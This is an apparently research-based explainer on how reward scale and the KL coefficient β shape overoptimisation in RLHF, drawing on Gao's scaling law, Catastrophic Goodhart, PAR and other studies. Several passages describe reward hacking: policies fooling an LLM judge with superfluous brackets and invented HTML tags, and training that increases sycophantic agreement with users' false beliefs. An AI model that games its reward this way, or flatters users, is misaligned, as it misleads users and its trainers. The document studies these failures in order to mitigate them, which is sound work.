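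Early stopping has better experimental support than non-Gaussian tails. Ziegler's runs moved closer to the frontier with more training, and Song and Zhu's effective β approached its nominal value when they trained longer in each round. The argument for non-Gaussian tails relies on counting possible responses, so it is very strong for responses of 24 tokens and much weaker for responses of 1,000. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by continuing to train at the same β. The KL divergence would keep rising if the run had stopped early, but would stay level if the policy had already reached an optimum limited by the tail. At that optimum, different responses to the same prompt would also have equal penalised rewards.

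## What does reward scale do to overoptimisation?

Making the rewards larger moves the optimum further along the reward–KL frontier, so its proxy reward rises. Its gold reward may rise too, but often only up to a peak. Reward scale affects which side of the peak the policy ends up on, but it can't raise the peak, because a developer could reach the same optimal policies by changing β.

In the three-response example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.2, so the reward model correctly scores B above A but badly overrates C.

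| λ | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 1.028 | 0.392 |
| 1 | 1.350 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 1.764 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 1.972 | 0.221 |

The gold reward peaks at 0.401, when λ is 0.80. Doubling the rewards at λ = 1 raises the proxy reward but turns a policy that is better than the reference model into one that is worse.

As λ grows, each response's log probability changes at the rate r − E[r], which gives a condition for the peak:

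dE[gold]/dλ = covariance of gold and proxy reward under the current optimum

The gold reward rises as long as the policy's higher-scoring responses also tend to be better. In the example, the covariance between the reward model's score and the gold reward is 0.142 under the reference model, zero at the peak and −0.033 at λ = 1. A reward model can therefore agree well with the gold standard on the reference model's responses and still steer training toward worse responses once the policy has moved away from them.

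### A law for the gold reward

Finding the peak takes many quality judgements, and human judgements are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. This gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

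Nearly all their PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the KL divergence kept growing during training. The team wrote d for its square root and found that the gold reward followed

gold = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The initial policy scores 0, and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores.

The slope of this curve is a − b ln d − b. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

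d = exp(a/b − 1)

where the gold reward is b times d. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, chosen for illustration, the peak is at d = 4.48, or 20.1 nats, and the gold reward there is 0.90.

If u is d divided by its value at the peak, the law becomes

gold / gold at the peak = u(1 − ln u)

Both constants cancel, so the curves for different proxies differ only in height and width. The policy has 85% of the maximum gain in gold reward at half the peak's d, and 61% at twice the peak's d. Gold reward returns to its starting value at 2.72 times the peak's d, which is 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence because KL is the square of d.

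The law can't be right very close to the reference model, where its slope is infinite. Gao's team tried other formulas, but they fitted and extrapolated less well. Their strongest test used a similar law for best-of-n sampling, gold = d(a − b · d), which they chose from data with n up to 1,000. It correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For PPO, the same value of a fit proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A smaller b makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger KL divergence. In the illustration, reducing b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gold reward there from 0.90 to 1.55. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

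### The critical tilt strength

The Gaussian formula, KL = λ²σ²/2, predicts how far a converged policy will move at a given tilt strength. Setting this equal to the KL divergence at the peak gives the critical tilt strength:

λ = √(2 · KL at the peak) / σ

If the peak is at 20.1 nats and the reward spread σ is 1, the critical λ is 6.34, which corresponds to a β of 0.158 for unscaled rewards. A converged policy with a larger λ is past the peak. If σ is 0.5, the critical λ doubles, and β can be as low as 0.079 before the policy passes the peak.

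Under the Gaussian formula, d is proportional to λ, so u is also the ratio of λ to its critical value. The table shows the effect of multiplying the rewards by different amounts, starting from the critical tilt strength in the illustration.

| Reward multiplier | λ | KL, in nats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 5.0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 6.34 | 20.1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 80.3 | 0.55 |
| 2.72 | 17.2 | 148 | 0 |
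| 4 | 25.4 | 321 | −1.39 |

Halving the rewards loses 15% of the gain and doubling them loses 39%. A developer who is unsure of the right scale should therefore prefer the smaller one.

This calculation assumes that the proxy rewards are Gaussian, with the same spread on every prompt. If the spreads differ, prompts with wide spreads will pass the peak while others are still short of it.

It also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Song and Zhu's policies reached only about a third of the tilt strength that their KL coefficient implied. A run with the same shortfall could stop at the peak even if its coefficient implied three times the critical tilt strength. Training it for longer at the same β would then push it past the peak.

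The most doubtful assumption is that the law for PPO applies to converged policies. Converged policies lie on the reward–KL frontier. PPO usually falls short of this frontier, but best-of-n nearly reaches it if rewards are Gaussian. In Gao's experiments, best-of-n improved and overoptimised at a much lower KL divergence than PPO. If a converged policy behaves more like best-of-n, the true critical tilt strength is lower than the formula gives.

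Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look much more alike if gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. That suggests using the other Gaussian formula, in which the gain in proxy reward is λσ². The critical tilt strength is then

λ = proxy gain at the peak / σ²

The two estimates agree for a run on the frontier. Suppose instead that PPO reaches its gold peak at 20.1 nats with a proxy gain of only 4 standard deviations, compared with 6.34 on the frontier. With σ = 1, the second estimate falls to 4, and it is probably the safer one to use.

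Either way, the developer needs some gold scores. Wang and colleagues sample a small number of responses from the reference model, score them with both the proxy and the gold standard, and adjust the tilt to maximise the estimated gold reward. This avoids the Gaussian assumption but, like any estimate from reference samples, works only fairly close to the reference model.

### Is the KL penalty just a way of stopping early?

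In one set of runs, Gao's team trained a policy with several KL coefficients, using 1.2 billion parameters each for the policy and the reward model. They found that the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A run with a penalty therefore followed the same curve as a run without one, but levelled off sooner. The team compared this effect to early stopping.

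The penalty raised the proxy reward at each KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged, so the extra proxy reward was all error and widened the gap between the two scores. The team therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and couldn't explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

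If the result holds generally, reward scale and β matter only because they determine where along this curve the policy stops. A developer who has made the rewards too large could get the same gold reward as with smaller rewards by saving the policy at an earlier step.

OpenAI's experiments for InstructGPT seem to conflict with Gao's, in which runs did no worse without the KL penalty. People rated the responses of models trained with a range of KL coefficients, and the best values of β were about 0.01 and 0.02. Models trained with β at 0 or 2 did poorly, which suggests the penalty was necessary.

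The results are compatible if the InstructGPT run with β = 0 had passed its peak by the time people rated it. Gao's team tracked each run throughout, while the InstructGPT comparison gives one rating for each β. The law predicts poor ratings at both ends and good ones in the middle for policies that stop at different distances. It also predicts little difference between β = 0.01 and β = 0.02. If the critical value were the geometric mean of the two, both policies would have more than 92% of the possible gain.

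The disagreement may still be real. People can notice faults that a gold reward model misses, especially if the gold model makes some of the same mistakes as the proxy. Ratings of the β = 0 model at several points in training would show whether stopping early was enough.

The KL coefficients can't be compared directly because the reward scales differed. InstructGPT's reward model estimated the log odds of human preferences. Gao's gold model labelled pairs with complete certainty, even when it scored the two responses almost equally. This tends to spread out the proxy's scores, and the team recalibrated the proxies only after training.

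A later experiment does compare the penalty with early stopping. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final responses.

| Policy size | Win rate before RL | No penalty | Tuned KL penalty |
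|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Here the penalty gave better models than early stopping alone, possibly because of the training algorithm. These runs made only one update per batch, so they had no equivalent of PPO's limit on repeated updates, and the explicit penalty may have mattered more.

The same paper shows that the value of a penalty depends on the reward's accuracy. In its experiments, models were trained on school mathematics problems, and either a fixed rule or a small language model checked their answers. The figures are the percentages of test problems the trained models solved.

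| Reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The larger model solved 37.5% of the problems before training. It lost almost all of that ability when it was trained on the judge's scores without a penalty. Policies in these experiments got undeservedly high scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. When the reward came from the fixed rule, the penalty didn't help the larger model and limited the smaller one's improvement. So a large tilt strength is much less dangerous when the reward is close to what the developer wants.

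However, a KL penalty can't prevent every loss in performance. In a separate experiment without the pretraining term, the InstructGPT team raised the KL coefficient β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The model still did worse than the original on standard language tests, and its reward dropped sharply.

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO has no reward scores to rescale, and β alone controls how far the policy has to move to express a given preference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, using seven values of β for each. The quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With the smaller values of β, which penalise divergence less,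 most runs performed best after a quarter of the data.

Gao's law for PPO fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of Gao's law for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the peak is much better established than the exact shape of the curve around it.

### Unwanted traits

Reward scale affects particular habits as well as overall quality. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact formula for any measurable trait g, such as agreeing with a user's false belief:

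change in average g = covariance of g and exp(λr) under the reference model / Z

The earlier approximation for small λ used the covariance with r itself, which can have the opposite sign.

For example, suppose half the reference model's responses to a prompt correct the user's mistake, and all score 1. The other half agree with the mistake, and nine-tenths of these score 0, but a tenth are charming enough to score 3. The agreeing responses average 0.3, so a developer might expect training to make them rarer.

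| λ | Share of responses that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 85% |

At λ = 0.5, training makes agreement rarer. Doubling the rewards cancels this improvement, and doubling them again makes agreement far more common than before training. A developer who tested only the smallest scale would miss this increase.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

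These averages predicted the results of best-of-n sampling. As n grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing scored higher and less common on the others. Raising n strengthens the optimisation, much as raising λ does, but the experiment didn't vary the reward scale or β. The researchers generated the scored responses by instructing the model to agree or disagree, so these may differ from the ones it would give unprompted.

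Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response. Let m₁ be the average of exp(λr) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the others. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

ln(m₁/m₀) / λ

or zero if this is negative. In the example it is 0.07 at λ = 1 and 0.86 at λ = 2. Suppose a developer tunes the penalty at λ = 1 and then halves β. The reward and the penalty are still in the same units, but the penalty is now less than a tenth of what the policy needs.

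### Light and heavy tails

Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality of a response plus an error. If quality and error are independent and Gaussian, with variances V and E, the optimal policy raises average quality by λV and average error by λE. Doubling the rewards doubles both increases, so scaling up the rewards never lowers average quality. If V is three times E, three-quarters of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true quality, whatever the value of λ.

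Gao's team made a similar argument and concluded that the falling gold reward in their experiments must have another cause. They suspected that the proxy became unreliable on unfamiliar text. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if, as t grows, the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e⁻ᵏᵗ for every positive k. Gaussian and exponential distributions have light tails.

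"Catastrophic Goodhart" treats the reward as the sum of quality and error. It proves that the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the KL coefficient β approaches zero, provided that quality and error are independent and both have light tails, quality has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution. Multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by that constant, so under these conditions a large enough reward scale would raise average quality to any desired level.

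That guarantee doesn't hold with heavy tails. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite average under the reference model, then for any proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, some policy achieves that reward within that limit. When error causes the heavy tail and quality has a light one, such policies can be no better than the reference model. This result holds even if quality and error are not independent.

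Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy could imitate the reference model 99.9% of the time and give responses that score above 10,000 the other 0.1% of the time. Its expected reward would rise by at least about 10, while its KL divergence from the reference model would be only 0.02 nats. A policy that instead gave responses scoring above a million one time in 100,000 would gain at least as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the chance of scoring above t were e⁻ᵗ, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

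Dividing every reward by 1,000 wouldn't help, because the tail would still be heavy and Z would still be infinite at every β. The KL penalty limits how often the policy can give extreme responses, but the reward from a single one may outweigh the penalty.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. Real rewards also have a maximum if the set of possible responses is finite, so the result is a practical concern only if that maximum is very high.

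They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly Gaussian, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

A sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about very rare responses, so the team also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was extremely improbable under the chat model. Using it 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the expected reward and 13 nats to the KL divergence, which is far too large an increase for so small a gain.

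These tests suggest that catastrophic failure is unlikely for the two reward models, though a light-tailed total reward doesn't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed. The tests also don't rule out ordinary overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on quality, in which case their reassuring theorem doesn't apply.

### Bounding the reward

A bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. Bounding also changes how much very good scores count relative to good ones, which multiplying by a constant can't do. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Preference As Reward (PAR), which replaces the reward with the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's response to one from the reference model. PAR averages this probability over ten reference responses by default, although one was enough in the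 paper's tests.

The probability is a logistic function, or sigmoid, of the response's lead in reward. The sigmoid's slope falls from 0.25 where the two responses score equally to 0.0066 where the policy's response leads by 5, so it acts like a KL coefficient that rises with the score. The paper lists a KL coefficient of 0.005, which for small changes in the raw score is equivalent to a β of 0.02 at no lead and 0.75 at a lead of 5. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to become better than the reference model, but very little incentive to push its scores into the range where the reward model is least reliable.

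Fu and colleagues trained a supervised 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the model's responses from before and after PPO. A win rate of 50% for the PPO-trained model would mean no improvement.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Subtract the running mean and divide by the running standard deviation | 0.1% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
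| Subtract the running minimum and divide by the running range | 70.9% |
| PAR | 75.4% |

Training on the raw reward ruined the model, and dividing the reward by the standard deviation didn't prevent this. Clipping didn't either, even though it limits each reward, perhaps because the limits move up with the running mean as the scores rise.

Dividing by the range did almost as well as PAR, even though it is only a linear rescaling at any moment. The range of a set of scores is much larger than their standard deviation, so this method greatly reduces the tilt strength. If the raw scores had a range of 20, a β of 0.005 on the divided scores would be equivalent to a β of 0.1 on the raw scores. In a separate test with untreated rewards, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Much of the improvement in the table could therefore come from a smaller reward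 scale, and a developer could get the same effect by raising β.

The sigmoid's shape does seem to help. PAR and the run with β = 0.1 reached similar proxy rewards, but PAR had the higher win rate. When Fu's team trained for a second epoch, PAR's win rate held up, while the win rate of the method using the range declined. A stricter comparison would tune β separately for each treatment, so that none gained an advantage from its scale alone.

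Bounding the reward doesn't correct the reward model's ranking. The sigmoid keeps the responses to each prompt in the same order, so as β approaches zero, the optimal policy still concentrates on the response the reward model scores highest. If that response is bad, PAR only slows the policy's shift towards it.

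## How should β change when the reward model changes?

Suppose a developer tunes β on one reward model and later switches to another whose scores have three times the spread. If β stays the same, the penalty per nat of divergence is a third as large relative to the reward. The code still runs without errors, and the reward curve may even look better than before, because the policy can move further from the reference model.

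For Gaussian rewards, the optimal policy's KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so tripling the reward's standard deviation σ makes the divergence nine times as large. At β = 0.25, raising σ from 1 to 3 increases it from 8 nats to 72.

### How much score scales differ

Published reward models have very different score scales. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found large differences in the scale and range of the scores that several models give to single tokens. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 models and warns against comparing raw score margins between them. A model's average margin between preferred and rejected responses shows how confident that model is, but a margin of 2 from one model may indicate less confidence than a margin of 1 from another.

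Some of these differences come from the kind of score each model gives. The scorers in *Poolwise* (2026) include Bradley–Terry models, models that combine Bradley–Terry training with regression on rated attributes, and general language models that rate helpfulness from 1 to 5. Ratings between 1 and 5 can't have a standard deviation above 2, whereas the log odds from Bradley–Terry models have no upper limit.

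### The first-order rule

The Gaussian formula for the divergence depends only on σ/β. To keep the divergence the same, the developer should change β in proportion to the reward spread:

new β = old β × (new σ / old σ)

If β was 0.05 with a reward standard deviation of 0.8, and the new reward model has a standard deviation of 2.4, the new β is 0.15. In both cases, the penalty per nat of KL divergence is one sixteenth of a standard deviation. For small λ, this scaling works for any distribution of rewards, because the divergence is then about λ²σ²/2.

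The match is exact if the new scores are a multiple of the old ones. Usually the new model also ranks some responses differently. The rule then keeps the distance roughly the same, but the policy moves in a different direction.

To measure σ for each reward model, the developer samples several responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them with both reward models. For each reward model, the developer then computes the variance of the scores for each prompt, averages the variances and takes the square root. Averaging the standard deviations instead would underestimate σ if the spread of scores differs between prompts, because the divergence depends on σ².

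Measuring the spread of rewards under both models takes little compute compared with training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, recommend scoring about 16 responses per prompt with both models before any switch. They used 200 prompts, which would estimate the spread with a standard error of about 1.3% if the rewards were Gaussian. All their sampling, scoring and reward-model training took under 100 GPU-hours, while the reinforcement learning runs took about 2,950.

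### Standardised rewards

Many developers apply the rule without writing it down. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during some runs, each time starting its final layer from random values and normalising the new scores to a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses. As with any fixed normalisation, this is equivalent to using a KL coefficient of βσ with the raw reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the raw scores on those responses. The equivalent coefficient therefore rises and falls with the spread of each new reward model's scores, as the rule requires.

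*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO code does something similar, with a mean and standard deviation from a fixed calibration dataset, so the choice of dataset matters. The paper's method rewards each segment of a response separately. Using one mean and standard deviation for all segments didn't train a good model, because early and late segments had different typical rewards and spreads. The method therefore uses a normaliser fitted to vary with the segment's position.

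Wang, Zhang and colleagues' original reward model had a raw standard deviation of 2.161. They used β = 0.005 on standardised scores, which is equivalent to 0.0108 on the raw ones. (GRPO's division by the group standard deviation goes further and rescales the reward throughout training.)

### Published values of β

The reward spread also matters when comparing published coefficients. Ouyang and colleagues found that values of about 0.01 and 0.02 worked best, whereas *SuperHF* (2023), which compares RLHF with a supervised alternative, reports its best RLHF score at 0.2. If the two reward models had the same spread, the *SuperHF* penalty would be at least ten times as strong. But if the spreads were 0.5 and 5, coefficients of 0.02 and 0.2 would both subtract 0.04 standard deviations of reward per nat of KL divergence.

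The two results also rest on different measures. Ouyang's figure comes from human ratings, while the *SuperHF* figure comes from average reward scores at the end of training, which were about −2.85 for coefficients up to 0.05, rose to −1.85 at 0.2 and fell to −2.13 at 0.4. *SuperHF* attributes the poor results at low coefficients to unstable training, so 0.2 may reflect the penalty its PPO setup needed to train stably more than how far the policy should move.

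### Only variation within prompts counts

Standardising has a weakness, because the usual standard deviation mixes two kinds of variation:

total variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompt averages

A reward model may score every answer to an easy question higher than any answer to a hard one. This raises the total variance of the scores without affecting the optimal policy. Because the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary, two equally good reward models can differ greatly in how much their average score varies from prompt to prompt.

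Suppose two reward models both have a total variance of 1, so standardising changes neither. The variance within prompts is 0.5 for the old model and 0.9 for the new one. At β = 0.25, the Gaussian formula gives a KL divergence of 4 nats at the old model's optimum and 7.2 nats at the new model's. The rule corrects this if σ is the spread within prompts, because it then multiplies β by √(0.9/0.5), or about 1.34, which gives 0.335.

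Differences of this size occur in practice. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models and put their rewards on a common scale by dividing each model's rewards by their standard deviation, pooled across all training prompts. The average variance within prompts still ranged from 0.314 to 0.630, so at equal β the Gaussian divergences would differ by up to a factor of two.

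The variances differ because the reward models were trained on different data. The model with a variance of 0.630 was trained only on pairs of responses sampled from the initial policy. The model with a variance of 0.314 was trained only on pairs from an existing dataset, and was worse at separating the responses that the policy produced. Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model can have a large spread on one policy's responses and a tiny one on another's. A developer who changes the reference model therefore has to measure σ again, even if the reward model stays the same.

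Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed the effect of unequal spreads during training. They made copies of a reward model that gave more or less reward for features such as headers and list markers, and standardised every copy with the original's constants. Three of the copies had clearly larger spreads within prompts than an unedited control. They later repeated the runs after rescaling every copy to the control's spread. The table shows how much further each copy moved the policy from its starting point than the control did, in nats per token late in training.

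| Original spread relative to the control | Extra KL, shared constants | Extra KL, equal spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| 1.39 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| 1.56 | 0.091 | 0.059 |

Equalizing the reward spreads removed between a third and almost half of the extra divergence. The rest probably reflects what the edited models rewarded, since these copies also had the largest edits. The repeat used three starting policies instead of six, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. In a later experiment, the team noticed that one of two edits meant to be symmetric had 1.35 times the reward spread of the other. They cancelled the runs before looking at any results and started again with equal spreads.

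Two reward models with the same average spread can still differ on individual prompts. Suppose the old model has a spread of 1 on each of two prompts, while the new one has spreads of 0.5 and 1.5. The root mean square of the new spreads is 1.12, so the rule raises β by 12%. This keeps the average divergence the same, but the divergence on the first prompt falls to 0.2 times its old value, and the divergence on the second rises to 1.8 times its old value.

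Equal spreads also don't guarantee equal progress. Razin's team divided each reward model's rewards by the square root of their average variance within prompts. Policies trained with the models that had shown more variance on the original common scale still tended to increase the reward faster.

### Unequal tails

Two reward models can have the same spread within prompts and still move the policy by very different amounts. The next term in the approximation for small λ shows why. If s is the skewness of the rewards, which is positive when the upper tail is longer than the lower one, then

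KL ≈ (λσ)²/2 × (1 + (2/3) · s · λσ)

At λσ = 0.3, a reward model with a skewness of 1 moves the optimum 20% further than a symmetric one. All the reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* had positive skewness, to differing degrees. The responses there were single tokens, so the figures for full answers may differ.

The approximation fails at larger λ, and so does the rule. For example, three reward models could each have a standard deviation of 1 on a prompt. The first has Gaussian scores, the second has exponentially distributed scores, and the third gives half the responses a score of 0 and the other half a score of 2.

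| λ | Gaussian | Exponential | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 nats | 0.22 nats | 0.09 nats |
| 0.9 | 0.41 nats | 6.7 nats | 0.28 nats |
| 4 | 8 nats | No optimum | 0.69 nats |

Matching the spreads would leave a developer wrong by about a factor of two for the exponential scores at λ = 0.45, and it is useless at λ = 4.

### Matching the divergence in training

A developer can measure the divergence instead of predicting it, by training with the new reward model at several values of β and keeping the run whose KL divergence matches the old run's. This accounts for the tails, the choice of KL estimator and any early stopping, which the rule ignores. An adaptive controller can search for β automatically.

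The main drawback of testing several values of β is the compute required. A single run at each value may also mislead, because Ziegler's team found that runs with the same β can end at quite different KL divergences.

A pilot run can suggest the next β to try. Under the Gaussian formula the divergence is proportional to 1/β², so

next β = pilot β × √(measured KL / target KL)

If a pilot at β = 0.1 reaches 18 nats and the target is 8, the next β is 0.15. That change may be too small, because real policies seem to respond less to β than the formula implies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues switched to a reward model that gave more reward for headers and lists, and trained for 400 steps at three values of β. They then estimated the level at which the increase in formatting over a control would plateau.

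| β | Long-run increase in formatting elements per response |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 |

At the optimum, each doubling of β should roughly halve the increase, but the measured increase was proportional to about β^−0.46, so each doubling reduced it by only about 27%. If the divergence grows as the square of the increase, as it does for Gaussian rewards, it is proportional to β^−0.92, and reducing it from 18 nats to 8 would require a β of 0.24. This estimate is uncertain because the measured exponent ranged from −0.59 to −0.24 across the three starting policies and the experiment measured formatting rather than divergence, so a developer will probably need more than one pilot.

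The team suggests that training itself adds an implicit penalty, which would make the effective coefficient β + β₀. They estimated β₀ at 0.0065, larger than most of the coefficients they tested. A later experiment gave 0.0029 after the reward for formatting was increased and 0 after it was cut, so the implicit penalty is still a conjecture.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

A developer can also estimate the optimal divergence without training, by reweighting responses from the reference model as Ziegler's team did. For n responses to one prompt with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the weights are wᵢ = exp(λrᵢ), and

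Z ≈ average of the wᵢ

E[r] ≈ Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

KL ≈ λ · E[r] − ln Z

The developer repeats this for many prompts and averages the results to estimate the whole KL curve. They then choose the λ at which the KL reaches the target and set β to 1/λ. Unlike the rule, this method requires no assumption about the shape of the tails.

Suppose four responses to a prompt score −1, 0, 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.37, 1, 1 and 2.72. The estimate of Z is 1.27, the expected reward is 0.462, and the divergence is 0.462 − 0.240 = 0.222 nats. At λ = 3 the weights are 0.05, 1, 1 and 20.1, and the estimated divergence is 1.00 nats.

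At λ = 3, one response has 91% of the weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a single sample. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 1.2 at λ = 3. For Gaussian rewards, it is about n · exp(−2 · KL) when n is large. Sixteen responses give an effective sample size of about six at 0.5 nats and two at 1 nat. At 8 nats, a developer would need about 9 million responses to each prompt for an effective sample size of one.

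The estimate also can't exceed ln n, however large λ is. This limit is 2.8 nats for 16 responses and 4.2 for 64. The true divergence may keep growing past it while the estimate stays flat. A developer who trusted the estimate would then conclude that a very low β was safe, and averaging over more prompts wouldn't remove the error. Reweighting is therefore a good check on the first-order rule near the reference model, but RLHF runs often diverge from that model by much more than reweighting can measure.

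### Recalibrating the scores

Human labels can also be used to put reward models on a common scale. Using pairs of responses held out from reward model training, the developer finds the multiplier t on the scores that makes the Bradley–Terry model best fit the labellers' choices. Multiplying every score by t expresses it in log odds of human preference, so a given β then sets the same penalty, in log odds per unit of KL divergence, for every reward model. Alternatively, the developer can leave the scores unchanged and divide β by t.

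The divergence can still change after recalibration. Suppose the old and new models both have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts, but when two responses differ by one standard deviation, labellers agree with the old model 73% of the time and with the new one 62%. The log odds are about 1 and 0.5, so t is 1 for the old model and 0.5 for the new one. At β = 0.25, the divergence at the optimum is 8 nats with the old model and 2 nats with the new one.

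That is an advantage if the new model is less accurate, because its score differences carry less information about what people prefer. But the multiplier also depends on who provides the labels. A judge that always picks the better of two nearly equal responses produces a larger t than people who often disagree. A fit on ordinary pairs is also weak evidence about the unusual responses that a policy produces after moving far from the reference policy.

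### A transformation with no single conversion factor

All these adjustments change β by one factor, or choose a new one for a single target. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show what happens when the relationship between two rewards isn't linear. They replaced the reward with

u = ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))) )

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, u is the log of the probability that a labeller prefers the policy's response to the reference response, so the optimal policy has the same Bayesian reading as in Korbak's example of inoffensive text.

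The transformation hardly changes reward differences among poor responses but greatly shrinks them among very good ones. For example, suppose two responses have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference response. At β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of generating the better one rather than the other by about ten. Training on the transformed reward raises those odds by about 1%.

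Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be helpful or harmless. For helpfulness, they set r_ref to the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the supervised model's responses to each prompt. They trained every policy for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for convergence, and chose KL coefficients that let them compare raw and transformed rewards at the same KL divergence.

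Their paper lists values of β/(1 + β) from 0.081 to 0.222 for the raw helpfulness reward and from 0.02 to 0.123 for the transformed one. The table converts these to β and pairs the two lists in order. This pairing assumes that runs in the same position were meant to reach the same divergence, which the paper doesn't state, though both lists have eight entries.

| β, raw reward | β, transformed reward | Ratio |
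|---|---|---|
| 0.088 | 0.020 | 4.3 |
| 0.094 | 0.024 | 4.0 |
| 0.101 | 0.029 | 3.5 |
| 0.111 | 0.033 | 3.4 |
| 0.129 | 0.041 | 3.2 |
| 0.152 | 0.056 | 2.7 |
| 0.192 | 0.081 | 2.4 |
| 0.285 | 0.140 | 2.0 |

If the transformation only changed the scale, the ratio would be the same in every row. The ratio varies even more in the harmlessness runs, from 6.2 to 1.6.

The pattern is explained by the slope of u, which is 0.88 for a response that scores 2 below r_ref, 0.5 at r_ref and 0.12 for a response that scores 2 above. With a large β, the policy stays near the supervised model, most of whose responses score below r_ref. As β falls, more responses score above r_ref, where the transformed reward rises little with further improvement. β then has to be much smaller than with the raw reward to reach the same divergence.

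The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence tested, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. Because the comparison is at equal KL, a difference in scale can't explain the improvement, as it might if the two rewards were compared at the same β. Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid did not change the results, as the theory predicts for a constant added to all rewards for a given prompt.

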